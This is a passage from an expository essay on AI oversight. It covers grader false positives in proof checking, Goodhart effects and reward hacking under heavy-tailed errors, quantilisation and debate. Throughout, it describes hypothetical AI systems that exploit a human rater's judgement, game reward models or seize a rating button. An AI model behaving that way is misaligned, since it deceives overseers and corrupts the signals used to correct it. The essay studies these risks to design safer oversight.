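The grader is equally accurate in every row, but on the hardest problems very few of the model's answers are right. Once a falls below e/(1 + e), here about 4.8 per cent, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. For only 5 per cent of accepted answers in the last row to be wrong, the grader would have to accept no more than about one in 19,000 wrong attempts. Testing the grader on problems that the model usually solves would not reveal this.

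### More attempts, more false positives

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same formula in a study of how models learn mathematics from their own solutions. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so on a single problem with fixed a and e, an accepted answer from the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one from the first.

More attempts do change which problems yield an accepted answer. An easy problem usually yields one within two tries. If the first accepted answer comes only on the sixteenth try, the model probably can hardly solve the problem. Rao and colleagues estimate a problem's pass rate as 1/N, where N is the attempt on which the first success comes. They then subtract the part that the grader's errors would explain and use the result as the estimate of *a* in the formula.

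With e at 5 per cent, the estimated chance that the accepted answer is wrong is about 5 per cent for N = 2, 37 per cent for N = 8 and 79 per cent for N = 16. At N = 20 the grader's errors account for the whole pass rate, and the estimate reaches 100 per cent. A single success is weak evidence for such a precise figure, but the chance also rises with every extra attempt when the calculation averages over the possible values of a.

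To test the prediction, the researchers had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times. An automatic check accepted a response if its final answer matched the reference. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then assessed 100 accepted responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to mathematicians | Wrong according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
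|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28 and 35 per cent could be chance, but the difference between 28 and 49 per cent is too large to be. The figures fit the explanation that extra attempts bring in harder problems. Because the groups differ in difficulty, the figures don't show that extra attempts make the answers to a given problem worse.

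The automatic check looked only at final answers, so many of its mistakes came from accepting lucky guesses. Rao and colleagues print an example from a different model that was asked for 1/b, where b is the decimal part of the square root of 2. The response calculates 2.42, produces strings of unrelated words and then gives 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. A grader that read the reasoning should reject it. But the two language models that did read the reasoning, on larger samples from the same groups, found at most about half as many wrong responses as the mathematicians did.

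### Sixteen votes out of sixteen

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to deal with this problem under time pressure, for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system used versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model and had no formal checker. For each contest problem, it wrote 384 proofs, graded them, and revised the best ones in further rounds of 192 attempts, up to eight rounds in all.

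Two specially trained versions of the model each graded every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got full marks all 16 times. The researchers chose such a strict rule because accepting a wrong proof would end the search for that problem. Rejecting a correct proof would do much less harm, since the proof would usually stay among the candidates for revision and the system could still submit it if nothing better turned up.

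They tested the rule on 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems: the 25 that the system had accepted and 275 that it had not. A separate jury of three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) decided which proofs were correct.

| Grader and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General-release version, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
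| Version trained on example proofs and gradings, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 (the rule used) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Allowing two dissenting votes raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The more selective of the two trained versions accepted eight wrong proofs on its own, and the other rejected six of them. Adding eight votes from the general-release version excluded only two more proofs, both of which were correct.

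This panel rejects most correct proofs, so the formula must include c, the probability that a right attempt passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong becomes (1 − a)e / (ac + (1 − a)e), which depends on the ratio e/c. That ratio is 1.1/18.7, or about 6 per cent, for the 16-vote rule and about 37 per cent for the 12-vote rule. On these proofs, acceptance under the 16-vote rule is therefore slightly weaker evidence that a proof is right than acceptance by the imaginary grader in the first table, which accepted 5 per cent of wrong proofs and every right one. The sample contained unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates for all the system's attempts would be different.

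The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 accepted proofs. Another lost one mark for a minor formality. The last scored zero because its argument relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all 24 of their judgements, so no change to the voting rule could have caught it. In terms of the simple model of an optimiser and a judge, a false answer had reached the maximum score, so the true answer's margin was at most zero. The search had made at most 1,728 attempts at that problem, whereas a perfect optimiser would consider every possible proof.

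Human graders marked the system's work at the olympiad itself. The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than needed for a gold medal. It accepted a proof on four problems, and all four proofs got full marks. It never accepted a proof on the other two and submitted its highest-ranked candidates, which got one mark each.

This is good evidence for the strict rule, though it comes from only four accepted proofs. The result also exposed a weakness in the test on practice problems. Both the system's own grading and the outside jury put the total at about 32, because they gave too much credit to the same two failed proofs. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model graders tend to miss the same errors. If so, some of the 23 proofs with full marks could also be wrong.

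### The cost of a stricter grader

Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it looks. In *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three models made five judgements of each proof, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 combinations of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. Twelve combinations failed this check, which required at least 90 per cent agreement with the human verdicts in its final round. In the 18 that passed, agreement averaged 94.3 per cent. The best grader the team trained on such data reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on a separate set of proofs graded by people.

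Instructions can make a grader stricter too. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had already graded. When a prompt made the models go through each proof step by step, most of them accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones, possibly because a step can look unjustified until one sees the structure of the whole proof. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and on flawed proofs, fell by 27.3 per cent.

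The smaller models made two typical mistakes. Sometimes they repeated an invalid step and approved it, and sometimes they filled a gap in the proof with their own argument and then gave the author credit. Naik and colleagues found a prompt that makes use of the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was substantial.

They also combined 12 judgements from eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the judgements were favourable. This reduced both kinds of error for the smaller models. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, improved its balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent on one set of proofs. Each prompt directs the model to a different kind of mistake, so the extra judgements add information that a stricter threshold can't.

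Asking the model the same question again adds much less. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) took up to 64 votes from a model on each proof. For any fixed limit on how many correct proofs could be rejected, the share of wrong proofs the model caught soon stopped rising as votes were added. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a given proof, but they don't raise that rate if the model usually misses the mistake.

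Nie and colleagues assume that experts will read every proof that passes, and that losing a rare correct proof is worse than accepting a wrong one. In the olympiad system, accepting a wrong proof was the worse mistake because it ended the search. Nie and colleagues measure the experts' workload by the number of accepted proofs they must read for each correct one. With the 5 per cent grader from the first table, that number is about 1.05 when half the attempts are right and about 51 when one in a thousand is. Rejecting more proofs would reduce the workload, but experts can't recover a correct proof that they never see.

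Their method grades proofs in two steps. The first goes through the proof at several levels of detail and proposes possible errors, and the second checks whether each error is real and serious, which is easier than judging a whole proof. With at most 5 per cent of correct proofs rejected, the method caught 70 per cent of wrong proofs on problems from the Putnam competition and 58 per cent on research-level problems. Using 16 votes on the whole proof caught 38 and 36 per cent, respectively. The researchers set the thresholds on the test proofs, so results on new proofs may be somewhat worse.

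Nie and colleagues also used the method, with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which announced a solution to a central problem in its field. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, although the main results remained valid after revision. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, it found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed.

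## Optimising sentences for a human's rating

When no proof checker can grade an AI system's output, the only score may be how good the output seems to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, examined this case in a comment on *Why I'm excited about debate*, a post by the researcher Richard Ngo. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a system outputs English sentences, and a human operator rates each one from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems. The operator can also type sentences to hint at what they want. The system learns about the world from a fixed webcam or an archive of the internet.

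Such a system could go wrong in ways that have little to do with judging sentences. Training might give it some other goal, or it might accept low ratings for a while in order to seize the rating button later. Yudkowsky sets these problems aside and supposes that the system seeks only the highest rating for its next sentence. He argues that it would still fail:

1. The system is useful only if its sentences get higher ratings than a person's would, so it has to search harder for high ratings than a person does.
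2. A rating is an imperfect proxy for the truth and usefulness of a sentence.
3. People can tell good arguments from bad ones only up to a certain intensity of search. Evolution matched this ability to the persuaders our ancestors met, who were other humans.
4. A much harder search will therefore find sentences that get high ratings by exploiting the operator's brain, possibly in ways that nobody could have predicted.

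To illustrate how a proxy fails, Yudkowsky describes a simplified version of AltaVista, an early search engine, that looks for omelet recipes by ranking pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". This works at first, because the people writing pages aren't trying to influence the ranking. Once the search engine is popular, spammers fill their Viagra advertisements with the word "omelet". The word was correlated with recipes among the pages that existed at first, but not among all the pages that someone could write.

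His example of an unpredictable exploit is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program writes to one part of a computer's memory so often that a bit flips in a protected part nearby. Somebody who knew only how the memory should work could read the attack's code and see no reason for it to succeed, and we understand human brains far less well than memory chips.

A system can also earn higher ratings by knowing more, so the first premise is less damaging than it looks. A dermatologist's sentences about a rash would earn higher ratings than a layperson's without any trickery. The third premise gives a reason to expect a limit, but no way to tell where it is. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much of a very high rating comes from quality and how much from error.

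### How much of a high rating is error

The rating of a randomly drawn sentence is U = V + D, where V is the sentence's true quality and D is the operator's error. For convenience, we use a scale on which all three average 0. We assume that V and D are independent and normally distributed (they follow bell curves), with variances a and b respectively. Variance measures how widely a quantity varies, as the average squared distance from its mean.

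To find the expected quality of a sentence with rating u, look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. Their covariance is a − k(a + b), which is zero when k = a/(a + b). For normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so learning U doesn't change the expected value of V − kU, which stays at 0. Therefore

expected V, given U = u, is u × a/(a + b).

In Yudkowsky's first example, quality and error both have a variance of 1, so a sentence rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 and, on average, the other half of its rating is error. In his second, the error has a variance of 10, so a sentence rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1, which is still better than the average of 0.

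The same formula applies to best-of-n, which draws n sentences and keeps the one with the highest rating. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of U is the square root of a + b. If both variances are 1, the chosen sentence has an average rating of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. Choosing by true quality would give an average quality of 3.24. If the error variance is 10 instead, the average rating is 10.75 and the average quality is 0.98. A million draws would raise that quality to 1.47. Additional draws raise the average quality by less and less, but never lower it.

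That result depends on V and D being independent. If they have covariance c, the multiplier becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which quality varies more than error. The multiplier is then always positive, so harder optimisation still improves quality, although ratings become almost useless for comparing the very best candidates.

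When error varies more than quality, the multiplier can be negative. If a = 1, b = 10 and c = −2, worse sentences tend to get larger upward errors. The multiplier is then −1/7, and the highest-rated of 1,000 sentences has an expected quality of −1.2, which is lower than that of a sentence picked at random. This is plausible for arguments, because someone who argues for a falsehood is free to say whatever sounds best.

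### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions make extreme values very rare. Suppose quality V and error D are both normally distributed with variance 1 and add up to a rating of 10. An even split of 5 and 5 is then about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10, so an extreme rating almost always reflects some real quality.

With a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A single enormous error can then be easier to find than a combination of moderate error and moderate quality. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) work out how fast the largest of n draws grows in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. If the chance of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ), the largest draw grows roughly like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles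 log n, which makes the largest error about 1.4 times as big for a normal distribution (θ = 2), but four times as big when θ = 1/2.

To see the effect on quality, suppose that V and D still have variance 1, but that one sentence in 10,000 also exploits some weakness in the operator. The exploit adds at least 20 to the rating, whatever the sentence's quality, and the chance that it adds more than t is (20/t)² for t ≥ 20.

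| Sentences drawn | Expected quality of the winner, no exploits | Expected quality of the winner, with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | about 0 |

With 100,000 draws, the pool almost certainly contains an exploit, which gets the highest rating, so the search does no better than picking a sentence at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The paper calls the point where true quality peaks the "hacking threshold". An overseer who sees only the ratings can't find it, because the ratings keep rising past that point.

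Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected quality of sentences rated above t falls back to the average as t grows. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Expected quality can fall below the average only if error and quality are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors tend to go with low quality, and optimisation drives expected quality down to its lowest possible value.

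Yudkowsky's scale stops at 100, so errors on it can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded score as one way to prevent their result. But the bound doesn't help much if manipulative sentences also reach 100, because true and false answers can then get the same rating.

Developers face the same problem when they train language models on human feedback. They train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the new model and the original. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its original probability. Kwa and colleagues showed that if rewards have a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward for an arbitrarily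 small penalty. Suppose the original model produces some text with a reward of a million once in a billion outputs. If the new model produces it once in a thousand outputs, the average reward rises by about 1,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.013.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although one of the tests on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. This is mildly encouraging about those reward models, but we can infer little from it about human raters under a much harder search. Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

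A judge's rare errors are also hard to find by checking ordinary outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model in which a language model occasionally gives bad answers, which the judge scores higher than good ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad and the judge scores bad answers one point higher. Training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^β, where β is the strength of the optimisation. At β = 7, bad answers make up just over half of the output, and at β = 14 they make up 99.9 per cent. Yet an expert who checked 100 answers before training would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones.

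Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore have experts label the kinds of answers an optimised model might produce, and use those labels to correct the judge before training against it. In experiments on clinical notes and flattery, this reduced exploitation of the judge, while labels on ordinary answers did not. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise concludes that a judge's accuracy on the highest-quality answers matters more than its average error. Expert labelling works when a physician can recognise a bad clinical note, but it wouldn't help with a sentence that fools the expert too.

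### Reasoning, debate and human-level output

Yudkowsky's third premise concerns what human reasoning is for, which he and Ngo also disputed. Ngo's post cites the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier for the claim that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments. Ngo finds this hopeful because, if reasoning helps people find the truth even though evolution favoured persuasion, debate between AI systems might also lead to the truth when their incentives are imperfect.

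Yudkowsky thinks the evolutionary claim is obviously false. Suppose a mutation makes one person respond to a new and better kind of argument. Nobody else finds that kind convincing yet, so the mutant becomes worse at guessing what will persuade others. The mutation can spread only if recognising good arguments has some other benefit, such as being right about the world. If reasoning had evolved only to persuade people, its rules would be arbitrary, and people could not have used them to build a spaceship.

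Ngo replied that he had put the claim too strongly. In his view, arguers tried to convince listeners, and listeners tried to distinguish better arguments from worse ones, so reasoning was never arbitrary. The two positions are then fairly close, since listeners can track the truth to some extent under both. But there is no reason in either position to think listeners could do so against a persuader much stronger than a human.

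Ngo largely agreed with the thought experiment and took it as a reason to pursue debate. He hopes debate will let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they can now. He expects it to fail eventually, but hopes it will first help researchers find a better way to align AI. Another commenter noted that people can check each step of a mathematical proof separately, and suggested splitting other arguments in the same way.

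Another reply is that nobody needs such a strong search, because many copies of a roughly human-level system could do a great deal of useful work without breaking anyone's judgement. Ofer, who also commented on Christiano's Opt post, raised this reply and answered that training a system to be both roughly human-level and aligned may be much harder than training one to get the maximum rating by breaking the operator's judgement, because the first goal is a narrower target. Ofer quoted Yudkowsky's view that exact imitation is harder than superior ability. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, than one whose games a scholar could not distinguish from his.

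I find the rejoinder convincing against a plan to maximise the rating and hope the system stops at human level. It is weaker against a system that starts as a rough imitation of people and then selects only lightly. Drawing 100 sentences and keeping the best does not require a perfect imitation of anyone, and in the table above it works nearly as well with exploits as without them.

### Whether to optimise a grader's output at all

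Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the mistake comes earlier, in building a system whose aim is a high evaluation. In the designs he criticises, an "actor" proposes plans solely to get a high grade from a "grader" that evaluates them. Such an actor is by definition looking for inputs that fool the grader, so making the grader cleverer uses resources to defend one part of the system against another.

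Turner illustrates this with two children. The first wants his mother to judge that he is working hard and behaving well, and the second wants to work hard and behave well. While they are young, they act alike. As the first child comes to understand his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously approves of plans that involve the teacher. If the child became superintelligent, he might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of his mother produce a score of ten million. The second child has no reason to look for any of this, however intelligent he becomes.

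Turner argues that the common reply, that evaluating a plan is easier than producing one, fails when the plan's producer knows how the grader works and is trying to fool it. He also argues that the complexity of human values isn't the cause of the problem. A superintelligent actor could exploit a grader for planting flowers just as easily, which suggests that the fault is in the design.

This is a fair criticism of Opt and of Yudkowsky's imagined system, which seeks only ratings. But selection can favour errors even when nothing in the system wants a high rating. In the best-of-n example, the exploit would still be selected even if a process with no interest in the operator's opinion had written every sentence. Turner's essay explicitly exempts the use of ratings during training to produce a system that cares about the real goal. But training on ratings is also a kind of selection, and if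 an exploit turns up, the ratings will reinforce it. Turner is probably right that the second child is safer, but a parent who sees only the behaviour can't tell early on which child they are raising.

### Quantilisation: sampling from the top fraction

An overseer can also keep the ratings but stop choosing the highest-rated sentence. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution P, such as the sentences a person might write, each weighted by how likely the person is to write it. It ranks the sentences by rating and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

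Sampling from the top 1 per cent makes each sentence in that group 100 times as likely as before, and every other sentence impossible. In general, a quantiliser picks a sentence x with probability Q(x) no greater than P(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm that x would do, which can't be negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x)h(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example that sampling from the top 10 per cent multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. The bound holds even if nobody knows which sentences are harmful. If a person would write a disastrous sentence once in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one at most once in 10,000.

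Best-of-n has a similar bound, because it can only pick a sentence that is among the n draws. The best of 1,000 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 1,000. If ratings are normally distributed, its average rating is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Sampling from the top 0.1 per cent has the same bound and averages 3.37, and Taylor proved that no other strategy with that bound gets a higher expected rating. Opt has no such bound, because it considers every possible string, however unlikely a person is to write it.

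The drawback is lower performance when the rating is good. The next table uses the earlier example, in which one sentence in 10,000 exploits the operator.

| Fraction sampled from | Maximum increase in expected harm | Share of picks that are exploits | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 times | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 100 times | 1% | 1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10% | 2.2 |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 times | 100% | 0 |

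An overseer who chose the top 10 per cent would be very safe from exploits but would give up almost half the quality available at 0.1 per cent. To choose well, the overseer needs some idea of how common the exploits are.

The limit on each sentence's probability also avoids the weakness of the KL penalty. KL divergence is an average, so a model can make a few outputs a million times as likely while barely raising the penalty. Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty for heavy-tailed rewards, based on Rényi divergence, that gives more weight to such large increases, whereas quantilisation rules them out for every output.

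*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is worth having. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than their ratings, but not much better. If the possible hidden losses are limited, either maximising or pure imitation has a better guarantee. If hidden effects can be huge in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. The base distribution might look fine because rare enormous benefits cancel out rare enormous harms, and a quantiliser could discard the benefits and keep the harms.

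Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In all three, a system trained to maximise the flawed score did badly on the true one, and the quantilisers beat it. Sampling from the top 1 per cent was clearly better than plain imitation on a task with a hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

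Repeated sampling weakens the bound. If a system writes a 20-sentence argument and samples each sentence separately from the top 10 per cent, a particular argument can become up to 10^20 times as likely as it was before selection. Sampling once from the top 10 per cent of whole arguments keeps the limit at 10 times, but the system then has to rank whole arguments.

Quantilisation has a second weakness that matters more for oversight. It protects against sentences that people rarely write, but many misleading arguments are ordinary. In the contract example, a hurried person might quote clause 3 and overlook the annex. Such arguments could make up most of the top 10 per cent, and a quantiliser would pick them without searching for exploits.

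Some methods still choose the highest-scoring answer, but first subtract a penalty for unusual answers, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for best-of-n. The forum post *when to use quantilization* warns that a system maximising such a mixed score tends to settle on one action, which could hide an unlimited loss. Best-of-n at least keeps its n-fold bound, because it chooses only among answers the base model has produced.

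### Moral and philosophical questions

People eventually discover many persuasive errors. A cook learns that the omelet recipe is wrong by trying it, and a company learns that it misread its contract when it receives a higher bill. Moral questions often can't be tested this way. Suppose a government asks whether to spend money on people alive now or on preventing dangers centuries away, and an AI system gives it the most convincing argument for one choice. The government can observe what the money achieves, but no observation will show whether it weighed present and future people correctly.

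Most of the remedies described so far need something to check against. Dandapanthula and colleagues' method requires experts who can give true scores, and Khalaf and colleagues' method requires such scores to find the hacking threshold. Quantilisation still limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution, but nobody can measure how much harm the base distribution's moral mistakes do. If professional philosophers grade an AI's arguments, which is the obvious way to train it to be a better philosopher, the training rewards whatever sounds right to them.

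Formal proof doesn't remove the problem, because people must still be persuaded of the premises. No program can check, for example, the premise that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live.

A developer could try to train a model to be bad at persuading people of falsehoods. People would grade its arguments on questions with provable answers, and training would penalise the model whenever they approved a provably wrong argument. The developer would hope that this habit carries over to ethics. It might, because models trained to behave badly in one narrow area have started to behave badly in others. But the model might instead learn to recognise which questions people can check and avoid persuasive errors only on those.

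One commenter on Ngo's post doubted that debate would help with moral questions. In Go, fixed rules determine who has won, so a program can search for good moves without changing what counts as winning. In a moral argument, the only rules are people's reactions, and a search for winning arguments will find where those reactions conflict with what people would endorse on reflection. Correcting the reactions first would be most of the work of alignment.

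Ngo's post makes the more modest claim that, for safety, reasoning only has to track the truth well enough to detect catastrophes. This is plausible for a plan that would obviously kill people, but less plausible for a plan based on a mistaken theory of what is valuable, because the argument for the theory may also convince people that the outcome isn't a catastrophe.

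## Debate between two perfect players

So far the judge has read one argument at a time, or two that took no account of each other. In the contract example, that let a misleading quotation beat the truth by 80 points to 55. Debate lets somebody answer the quotation. Irving and colleagues set it up as a game:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
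3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the whole exchange and picks the player who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One player's win is the other's loss, and each tries only to win.

Developers run these debates during training. Afterwards they can stop at step 2 and simply use the answer.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until the losing player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice isn't allowed to switch her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali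 beats Alaska and would lose.

### A maximum and a maximum of minimums

Let J(a, x) again be the judge's score for answer a after reading argument x. The most convincing single argument for a scores

B(a) = max over x of J(a, x).

Now suppose an opponent can reply with a text y, and let J(a, x, y) be the score for a once the judge has read both. The opponent chooses the reply that lowers the score most, so the best score that a can get is

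D(a) = max over x of [min over y of J(a, x, y)].

If the opponent may also stay silent, which leaves the score at J(a, x), then replies can never raise the best score for an answer, so D(a) is at most B(a). Debate helps when replies lower the scores of false answers by more than the score of the true one.

The next table gives two possible arguments for each answer in the contract example, again with invented scores.

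| Answer | Argument | Score with no reply | Strongest reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is fixed (false) | Clause 3 fixes it for the term | 80 | The annex makes an exception to clause 3 | 15 |
| The price is fixed (false) | Suppliers in this trade usually fix their prices | 60 | This supplier may not follow the custom | 30 |
| The supplier can raise it (true) | Clause 14, the definition on page 212 and the annex, read together | 55 | Nobody would bury a price rise that deep | 45 |
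| The supplier can raise it (true) | Suppliers usually leave themselves a way out | 40 | This one may not have | 10 |

The false answer wins by 80 to 55 without replies, but the true answer wins by 45 to 30 when replies are allowed. Replies also change the best argument for the false answer. A perfect player who expects a reply appeals to custom instead of quoting clause 3, because the quotation fails once the opponent mentions the annex.

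All this depends on the judge understanding the reply. If the judge found the annex confusing and lowered the score for the clause 3 argument only to 65, the false answer would win by 65 to 45. Irving and colleagues state the general condition as their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where it holds.

Replies can be misleading too. Bob might answer the true argument by falsely claiming that a later amendment cancelled the annex, which lowers the argument's score from 55 to 20. The false answer would then win by 30 to 20. If Alice gets another turn, she can point out that the contract has no amendments. The value of the debate is then a maximum of a minimum of a maximum, and each further turn adds another maximum or minimum.

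The judge still reads only one line of argument, although a debate with six turns and ten options per turn could go a million ways. That line is informative because both players chose their best option every time. Similarly, a beginner who can only count the score at the end of a game of Go learns something about which of two professionals is stronger.

### From NP to PSPACE

Suppose the judge is a fast program H that outputs only 100 or 0. Taking the maximum over x then tests whether there is an x that gives 100, and taking the minimum over y tests whether every y gives 100. With a single argument, the judge can settle NP questions. Adding one reply extends this to Σ2P, the class that was out of reach for Christiano's Opt. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE.

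PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the program runs. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much larger. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. Their proof uses the standard result that every such problem can be written as a chain of "there is" and "for every" that ends in a quick check. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program could work out the result of perfect play by trying every debate in turn, storing only the current one.

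Counting primes shows what the extra turns achieve. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says 173. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says 97 and 76. The judge checks that these add up to 173. Because 173 is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to the second. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after ten halvings she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 1,023 is prime. The judge can see that it is 3 × 341. If she had said 172, she could have told the truth at every step, and Bob would have had no false claim to point to. Nobody could read a list of all the primes below a 100-digit number, but a debate over how many there are would need only about 330 halvings.

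The judge may need to read very little even of one debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a method called cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its two inputs and its output. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

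A lone prover can also reach PSPACE by answering a judge's random questions, a result known as IP = PSPACE (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026). But the proof of that result fails when the calculation includes calls to a black box, and debate theorists treat human judgement as one, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The argument for debate still works with a black box, because the players can narrow their disagreement to one question for a person.

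### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes these assumptions about the judge:

- The judge is a fixed program that runs in polynomial time and applies its rule without error.
- The designer has chosen the rule to suit the problem, so that the player arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when "yes" is true.

It makes these assumptions about the players and the question:

- Both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
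- Their interests are exactly opposed.
- Both know the judge's rule, the question and everything said so far.
- The number and length of their statements grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.
- The question has a definite answer, and nothing in the game depends on chance.

The last condition excludes some useful questions. Suppose Alice has to describe a typical run of a simulation in which each step involves a coin toss. She could report a thousand heads in a row. Bob can't win by pointing to any one step, because heads is always a plausible result, even though the run as a whole is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open how a natural debate could handle this.

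Perfect play is an even stronger assumption. Players with limited computing power may fail to find a flaw that exists, and Li and colleagues, among others, design debate rules for such players. Training also has to discover good play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier work mostly analysed players who already know how the judge decides. In their model, players have to learn this from verdicts, and two opposed players can never learn some problems that two cooperating players learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

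Wrong verdicts also cause more mistakes in this model than in ordinary learning. A standard learner that receives k wrong labels makes about k mistakes, plus some smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems that a learner can master with d mistakes when every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. These are worst cases, and we can't infer from them how often a real debate would behave like this. But because they are possible, a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time doesn't guarantee an equally accurate system.

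### The MNIST experiment

AI systems could not hold a useful debate in ordinary language in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. The two players saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed.

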